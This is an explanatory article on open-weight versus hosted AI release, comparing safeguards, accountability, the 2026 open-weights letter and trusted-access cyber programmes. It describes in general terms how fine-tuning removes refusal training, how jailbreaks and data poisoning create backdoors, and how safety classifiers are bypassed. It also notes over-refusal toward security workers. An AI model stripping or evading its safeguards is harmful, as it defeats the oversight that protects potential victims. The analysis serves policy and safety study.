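# Open access to AI models and safeguards against misuse

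## How AI models are released and guarded

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output becomes useful. To answer a request, a computer then runs the user's text through a long calculation with the weights. The organisation that trained the model decides who gets the file. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (a hosted model), or it can post the file for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Several arrangements fall between these two.

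The decision affects who benefits from a model and who can examine it. It also affects misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks or planning an attack with a pathogen. Developers have built safeguards against misuse, but many work only while the developer holds the weights.

### What a person can do with the weights

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can read a user's request, block it, keep a record of it or close the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on any suitable machine they choose without anyone else knowing. This privacy lets a hospital use the model on patient records that may not leave the building, but it also lets a fraudster use the model without the provider seeing.

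People who download a model can also change it, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, mentions fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning on different examples can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that a downloader can merge the model with others, compress it for cheaper hardware, connect it to tools so that it acts as an agent, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

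Sayash Kapoor and colleagues list five distinctive properties of open weights: broader access, greater customisability, local use and adaptation, no way to take access back, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Zhang (2026) uses this list in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) also cite it in *The Model Openness Framework* and stress that the properties bring both benefits and risks. Even the last two have benefits, since a business that builds on downloaded weights need not fear that its supplier will cut it off or read its data.

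A model's size limits who can run or alter it in practice. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models, although people can rent stronger machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect that mostly well-resourced groups will be able to tamper with frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. But a single such group can strip out the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else.

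### From internal use to full open source

Solaiman placed model release methods on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale.

Under the most restrictive approach, a company keeps a model for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. A company can also limit access to vetted partners, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. A public hosted service admits anyone who signs up, either through an app, like the image generator Midjourney, or through a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software. Some providers also sell hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model by supplying training examples, while the provider runs the training and keeps the altered weights. Customers can also use this service to attack the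 model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a hosted model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning interface, but they add that the provider can detect such an attempt and revoke access.

Open-weight releases such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 let anyone download the weights and run the model themselves, but do not include the training data. A full open-source release adds the data and the code. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published its language model GPT-J this way.

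Some proposals fall between fully open and fully closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers of powerful but scientifically useful models grant downloads only to credentialed researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with their data. Solaiman considered such restrictions unreliable because anyone who receives a file can share it, but granted that they still pose a barrier. In 2022, Stability AI tried an even stricter arrangement, first offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

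Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", a term with a stricter meaning. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the AI system for any purpose. The developer must also provide the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, as described by White and colleagues, lists 17 components, including weights, code, data and documentation, and sorts releases into three classes by how many of these the developer publishes under open licences.

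The phrase "for any purpose" means that a developer whose licence bans harmful uses loses the right to the label. The international BigScience project published the weights, data and code of its language model BLOOM, but White and colleagues class it as only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it. Neither scheme measures how dangerous a model is. For misuse, the more important boundary is the point that Zhang marks on the spectrum of access where the weights become public.

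### Which safeguards work at each level

Six kinds of safeguard are common across developers. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can run safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. It can also check who opens an account, monitor what users do, and withdraw access or the whole model.

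In the table, "yes" means that the developer can apply the safeguard and the user cannot switch it off. The safeguard can still fail, because some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get past the safeguards of hosted models too.

| Safeguard | Internal use or vetted partners | Public hosted service | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Open source with data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
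| Training to refuse | Yes | Yes | Partly | User can remove it | User can remove it |
| Safety classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | User's choice | User's choice |
| Account checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Usage monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Most of the change comes between hosted fine-tuning and open weights. Filtering the training data is the safeguard that holds up best when weights are open, because the developer does it before the weights exist and the user has no filter to switch off. But a user can still give the model the missing material in a document or a search result, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, or train it back in. Full open source may weaken the filter a little further, because the Open Source Initiative requires developers to publish their filtering methods and code, and a reader can learn from these what kind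 of material the developer removed.

Classifiers are still somewhat useful after an open release. Tse and colleagues concede that anyone with the weights can bypass them trivially, but expect them to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users, and give other companies a starting point for their own protections. Many people use open-weight models through another company's hosted service, and that company can check accounts and monitor use as the original developer might have, though a user who dislikes the checks can switch to another host or download the weights.

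These basic facts are more credible because both sides of the debate agree on them. Toh and Jain want the most capable models kept off public download sites. Tse and colleagues include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its GLM models as open weights and has a commercial interest in doing so. Both groups accept that a developer can't control a copy of a published model once someone has downloaded it.

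### Why publication runs one way

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional". The owner of a hosted model can publish its weights later, but nobody can make a published model hosted-only again.

People can copy model weights like any other file. A developer that regrets a release can delete the official page, and platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the copies they host. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined person can still look for a copy on another site or use one already saved. Flaws are also harder to correct after the weights are released. A company that runs a model for its users can fix a flaw for all of them at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only post a better version and hope that people switch. Products built on the old version keep its flaws until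 their makers replace it.

By the time a model is recalled, there may also be many versions of it to recall. Toh and Jain observe that public repositories hold millions of models, and that a substantial share of these are altered or compressed versions of relatively few originals. The developer of an original has no list of the versions made from it.

Waiting therefore keeps more options open than publishing does, but it delays whatever good the open model would have done. Z.AI used such a delay for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, whose account is partly the company's own, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through a programming interface, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

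Hosting is not wholly secure either, since an outsider can steal the weights or an insider can leak them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Thieves would get the model without any of the preparation a developer makes before an intended release.

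### What accountability consists of

Both camps appeal to accountability but often mean different things by it. The word covers at least five abilities, and a developer can have some without the others.

The first is the ability to identify users. A hosted provider can require an account and proof of identity. The publisher of open weights may know who downloaded the official copy, but not who received copies after that. Developers can plant hidden markers in a model that show which original a modified version came from. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat these markers with some effort, and even a working marker doesn't identify the user.

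A hosted model's provider can search its records for signs of misuse, but a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. Open-weight developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as altered versions that turn up on public sites or patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. Hosted providers see what users ask but often have little idea what users do with the answers. They may also hold records that they never examine.

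Publishing a model removes the developer's ability to correct or withdraw it more completely than it removes any other control. Microsoft was able to take its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages. It could not have withdrawn Tay if thousands of people had been running their own copies.

Openness has the advantage in disclosing risks. Any developer can publish its test results and a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and where it fails. Outsiders who hold the weights can check these claims without asking permission, and can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. With a hosted model, they depend on the access that the provider grants. The central trade-off in Solaiman's gradient is that more open systems are easier to audit but harder to control.

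Compensation for harm depends on law as well as technology. An injured person needs somebody to sue and evidence linking that party's conduct to the harm, so compensation depends heavily on identification and records of use. When somebody modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose, Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible, and Tse and colleagues leave the question open. A hosted provider's logs may show who misused the model, but they do not establish whether the provider itself owes the victim anything.

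### Releases from 2019 to 2026

The first prominent dispute about whether to publish weights concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company had trained four versions but at first published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which is largely OpenAI's own account, the company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

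During the delay, four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University, for example, tested how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined what extremists could do with the model. OpenAI staff meanwhile monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no clear sign that anyone was acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring would miss states and sophisticated criminals. The delay also did not stop others from reproducing GPT-2. Students at two universities did so independently, and while one of them decided against publication, another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

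Large companies became more restrictive afterwards. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a hosted interface. In her 2023 survey, Solaiman found that models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. She saw two possible reasons for this: more powerful models carry greater risk, and a growing number of large companies can build a model and keep it to themselves.

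From 2023, Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models under a licence that prohibited certain uses, and by 2024 the largest Llama was competitive with hosted models. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Llama models were used for military purposes despite an explicit prohibition, and concludes that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. One case cannot show how often users ignore such terms, but the conclusion is plausible because a developer can hardly enforce a licence against uses it cannot observe.

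In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems in steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as o1, a hosted OpenAI model, on several benchmarks, and its licence let people use and alter it with few restrictions. Alibaba's Qwen models also became more widely used that year.

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In 2019 the company had held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and watched for misuse of the smaller ones. This time, its staff fine-tuned one of the new models for harmful purposes before the release and reported that the result stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published that August by the British government's AI Security Institute, described the summer's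 open releases as the most capable to date, based on reported test results.

By mid-2026, access to frontier models ranged from restricted to open. Anthropic was restricting Mythos, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the AI Security Institute put open models only four to seven months behind hosted ones in cyber capabilities.

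## The case for publishing model weights

By the summer of 2026 the most capable open-weight models came from China, and the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). On 24 July, four days after those reports, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft had shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

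The signatories write that in the 1980s, the prevailing belief was that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Programmers who published their code challenged that belief, and open-source software now supports most of the internet and systems that the American military uses. The signatories expect AI to follow the same path. They think a country gains more from getting good models into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than from owning the best model, and that open weights are an important way to do that.

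### Cheaper models and more competition

The signatories argue that open weights let an organisation build on an advanced model without paying to train one. It can give routine jobs to a small, cheap model and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. The economist Taboga (2026) adds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that publication limits what anyone can charge, because any company can rent chips, run the model and sell access. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output (a token is roughly a word), while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60.

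Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared open and hosted models using 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. MIT Sloan reported that open models achieved about 90% of the performance of hosted ones at release and cost 87% less to run, yet handled only 20% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving work to open models wherever they were better value would save about $25 billion a year. Nagle also presented the study on the blog of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. The estimate extrapolates from one marketplace, and the saving would be smaller if customers were getting something for the higher price. Taboga thinks they were paying for reliability, integration with other software, and not having to migrate.

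By July 2026, the difference depended on which models one compared. Taboga reports the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a standard set of tests, on six leading models.

| Model | Release | Cost of running the tests | Output speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Hosted | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hosted | $3,443 | 69 |
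| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Hosted | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 cost less than the three hosted models closest to it in ability, but it was the slowest of the six models. The cheapest model was hosted, so a low price doesn't require open weights. A company that runs a downloaded model itself also takes on new costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, lists computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation among these costs, and recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a given quality.

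Customers have nonetheless moved quickly towards open models. Taboga estimates that hosted models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Traffic to those models nearly tripled over the six months, but OpenRouter's total traffic grew almost eightfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so other businesses have probably moved more slowly. Download figures also suggest a move towards open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Lambert and Brand's company, Interconnects AI, later signed the letter.

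The signatories also expect open weights to keep developers, cloud companies and chipmakers competing, and so to spread the gains from AI widely. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the market for access to language models became less concentrated over three years, with its Herfindahl–Hirschman index falling from 4,558 to 2,086. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and a monopoly scores 10,000. New hosted competitors could have caused much of the fall, however.

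Taboga doubts that open weights spread the gains as widely as the signatories hope. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, shares in two other Chinese developers of open models, Z.AI (listed as Zhipu) and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%, while futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Other news moved markets during the same days, so these figures are weak evidence of the release's effect. But they fit Taboga's explanation that most customers buy a complete service with tools, support and a contract, and that a free model supplies only one part of it. On this view, cheap models hurt companies that sell little else and help those that already own the cloud services or the customer relationships.

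### Control over data and models

The signatories also want customers to be able to keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs, and avoid depending on one supplier. Two committees of the US House of Representatives found companies doing this, although the committees' Republican chairmen disapproved. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, and the committees accepted that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers.

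Hosted models can also become unavailable at short notice. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts. A business running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could abandon most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and a user who wants a better one still needs somebody to train and publish it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that this reliance could become a trap. They report that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial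 users to negotiate separate terms. Companies would keep the copies they already have, but the next version could cost them more.

### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who uses a hosted model can usually see only its inputs and outputs. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines what access to the weights adds. It compares more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights with more than 130 that used closed models. It identifies eight broad kinds of use, of which five were possible only with the weights, two mostly needed them, and one did not. The uses that need weights include training a model further to expand its general knowledge, compressing it, combining it with other models, and measuring how well it runs on particular hardware.

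Safety research often needs the weights too, especially interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Tse and colleagues note that a programming interface alone does not expose these. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful interpretability result. The internal mechanism that makes a model refuse requests is largely the same across languages, but models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. This helps explain why some jailbreaks work better in less common languages, and other studies have shown that safety training in more languages reduces the problem.

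It is harder to say how much research would be lost without open releases. The CSET researchers chose their 250 publications because the work required weights, so the number doesn't measure the share of AI research that requires them. Much of the work that does could also continue on older models, and even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls less capable open models "a public good". The research argument for open releases is strongest for abilities that only the newest models have, because outsiders can't study the internal workings of those abilities in an older model.

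### Many examiners and no single point of failure

The signatories go further and claim openness may be one of the most important paths to safe AI. They point out that hosted models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. When many teams have the weights, more people can look for faults and develop safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that access to the weights lets teams test a model with the same tools an attacker would use, which is more realistic than probing it through an interface.

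The signatories also worry that a few closed models become "single points of failure". If thousands of businesses rely on one provider, a breach or shutdown there affects all of them. Downloaded models remove that dependence on one company's servers, but Tse and colleagues warn that many products built on the same few open models inherit the same flaws and can fail together.

### Why the signatories oppose a ban

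The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a model is public, its developer cannot control it, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. According to the House committees, this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Composer 2 was a well-known company's flagship model, and a model that a criminal group altered in private would be much harder to notice.

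The signatories still think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability. In their view, a ban would leave critical technology with a few providers whose own models are not inherently safe, and restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They want governments instead to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, give startups and researchers more computing power, and tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

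This is a good argument against a general American ban on publishing weights. Such a ban would not remove the Chinese models that people have already downloaded, and it would stop American companies from offering alternatives to them. But few prominent critics want a ban, and Amodei said in reply to the letter that Anthropic had never advocated one. The argument is weaker against narrower rules, such as a requirement to test a model for particular dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. The signatories don't say what evidence would be enough to justify a restriction. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier with open weights than with a hosted model, because a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them.

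### How far the comparison with software holds

The signatories' safety argument relies heavily on open-source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Programmers often call this the many-eyes principle, meaning that if enough independent people read the code, somebody will spot each mistake. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the comparison and found that it fails in several important respects.

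People can read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and the training data, even when a developer publishes it, is too vast for anyone to inspect closely. A few poisoned documents in that data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Users of open-source software can also rebuild a program from its published code and check that it matches their download bit for bit. They can't do this with a large model. Retraining one is very expensive, and because training is partly random, even an honest repeat would almost certainly produce different weights.

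Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but fine-tuning a model to remove a dangerous behaviour is unreliable and sometimes only hides the behaviour better. Zingg and colleagues therefore conclude that the only certain fix is to retrain the model from scratch.

For misuse, the most serious difference between a software flaw and an unsafe model is who suffers when users don't install the fix. A hole in a company's web server mainly endangers that company and its customers, so the company has good reason to update, and each update leaves attackers with fewer targets. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. The attacker has no reason to install a safer version, and honest users who install it don't protect the victims.

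Nvidia, which launched an alliance in support of open models three days after the letter, accepts that people can strip out safeguards or repurpose a model for cyberattacks. But it argues that these risks "are not unique to open systems" (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), and that defenders respond faster when they can inspect and adapt a model on their own machines. On this view, the solution is to repair the software that attackers would target, and open models help many more people find and fix its flaws. This argument has some force for cyberattacks, provided that the repairs come in time, but much less for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body the way they can patch software.

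The comparison with open-source software works better for the people who run a model than for everyone else. A hospital that downloads a model can test it for errors on its own patients' records, adjust it and decide when to update it, much as it could with open-source software. The many-eyes principle also applies to the ordinary code that comes with a model. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code in some models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Reviewers can catch such code by reading it.

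Supporters use the same history to predict economic benefits. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges that any similar benefit from open-weight models is an inference with little direct evidence. Taboga points out that volunteers wrote much early open-source software, whereas companies spend large sums to train today's open models. These companies publish the models for strategic reasons and could stop. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Mozilla, another signatory, that put open models at 20% of use but only 4% of revenue. Low prices benefit users but leave less money for training the next open model.

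### What the signatories stand to gain

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, and demand for them grows with every additional model people run. Dell sells servers, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in startups that can build on cheap models, and DoorDash already uses many such models. The model developers among the first 25 signatories, including Meta and Mistral, had all published weights before signing.

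Google and OpenAI have less obvious reasons for signing the letter, since both earn money mainly from hosted models and cheaper alternatives could reduce their margins. Taboga's account of the software industry suggests that a company that controls the infrastructure or the customers gains when the products used alongside them become cheaper. Microsoft, for example, once fought the open-source system Linux but later sold support for it on its own cloud. Google and OpenAI also publish smaller open-weight models, and signing the letter did not oblige them to publish their best ones. Anthropic, which did not sign, also sells hosted models and has a commercial interest in the opposite policy.

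Commercial interest is clearest in the letter's passage on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The signatories call it a legitimate and widely used technique, and want governments to address unlawful copying through narrower rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Taboga describes the accusations as contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train Kimi K3. If the accusations are true, some of the savings that open models offer come from work paid for by a competitor that sells access to hosted models.

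## The case for access through a controlled service

The signatories of the July letter concede that a developer cannot control a model once its weights are public. Supporters of hosting see this as the reason to keep the most capable models on the developer's own computers. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named and defended this approach in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model without ever receiving a copy. The developer restricts what they can do with it and stops them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane thought cloud services suited this best, because a developer has much less control over software that runs on a user's own machine.

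A laboratory that publishes a model makes all of the model's abilities available, harmful or not. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed structured access for laboratories whose models have a broad range of abilities. Under this approach, the developer can withhold the dangerous abilities and let people use the rest.

### What a host can do

A company checking its own website for flaws and a criminal trying to break into it may send a model the same request. Besides the request itself, the host can check who holds the account, what else that person has asked for, and whether many accounts are sending similar requests. It can then block an answer, ban a user, or change the safeguards for everyone at once. For example, when Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the export-control suspension, every user got the model with an improved classifier.

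A host can also set different limits for different people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The company gave the public Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. A developer can't separate users this way with an open release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove any safeguard that a trusted user can.

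The best argument for hosting is that it lets a developer control who can use a model's dangerous abilities, and this argument gets stronger as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both security teams and criminals would like to have that ability.

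The host's advantage depends on monitoring its users, which reduces their privacy. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that customers who don't want the company to keep any of their data might face limits on using its most permissive models.

### How trusted access works

Safeguards that stop attackers also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers faced high refusal rates across frontier models. To address this, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, a programme that relaxes the safeguards for people who prove their identity.

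An individual applies with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes, as Willison noted. An organisation may have to describe its security work, the tasks it wants help with and the account it will use. OpenAI reviews the request, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security more broadly. Customers cannot pay for approval. After approval, OpenAI makes its classifiers less likely to block the applicant's requests. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers.

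By May 2026 the programme had three levels.

| Level | Proof of identity | Security work the level is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No special proof | Reviewing code, fixing flaws and planning defences |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Identity check for individuals, or a review of the organisation | Also analysing malicious software, judging how serious a flaw is and testing whether a fix works |
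| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Further approval, stronger verification and tighter account controls | Also simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. It refused when the user asked for a test on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local test server. The user had given only the website's address and no evidence of permission to attack it. At the highest level, then, protection against misuse depends mainly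 on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

Some activities remained prohibited after approval. In May, OpenAI's list included stealing credentials, hiding inside a network, maintaining access to it, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems.

The limits changed within three months. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows the model answering a request for a tool that gets past the password store on Apple computers and decrypts the cookies in a user's browser. GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused the same request. An authorised tester may need such a tool, but a credential thief would ask for it too. Company policy therefore determines what stays blocked for everyone, and the company can loosen or tighten that policy at any time.

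OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained for security work. OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
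|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference here because it removes only the classifiers around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained to refuse such requests, and Blue does not change that training. Blue is more useful for routine defensive work that the classifiers block by mistake.

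Access requirements have become stricter as the models have improved. By late November, individuals could apply for Blue but not Red, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, required separate approval on top of Red. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

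It is hard to tell how many people the programme has reached. In April OpenAI said it planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. SpecterOps, a security company in the programme, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for some work that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. But many of the results OpenAI publicises come from its own staff, who used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two linked flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. These results are good evidence of the model's ability, but they don't show how much the programme's members have achieved.

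### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed $100 million in usage credits to the project. Participants otherwise paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. The partners also used Mythos Preview for other security work, such as helping to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at one bank.

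Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, but outside firms checked some of its other results. Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed with the severity rating in only 62.4% of cases, so the model is good at finding flaws but often overstates their severity. Repairs were much slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

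In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A few partners then received Mythos 5. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which is more like OpenAI's scheme because it lets approved professionals use its models without some of the cyber safeguards.

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which suggests an even shorter lead. If so, the main benefit of withholding a model like Mythos is the repairs that defenders make in those months, and the slow pace of repair reduces that benefit.

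### Licences and bans

One developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. Some people therefore want legal limits on which models a company may release. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate panel for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Altman had changed his position by 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

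A licensing agency could still let some developers publish weights, but some people would rule that out for the most capable models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. Toh and Jain hold a similar view. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Anthropic has not gone that far but has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

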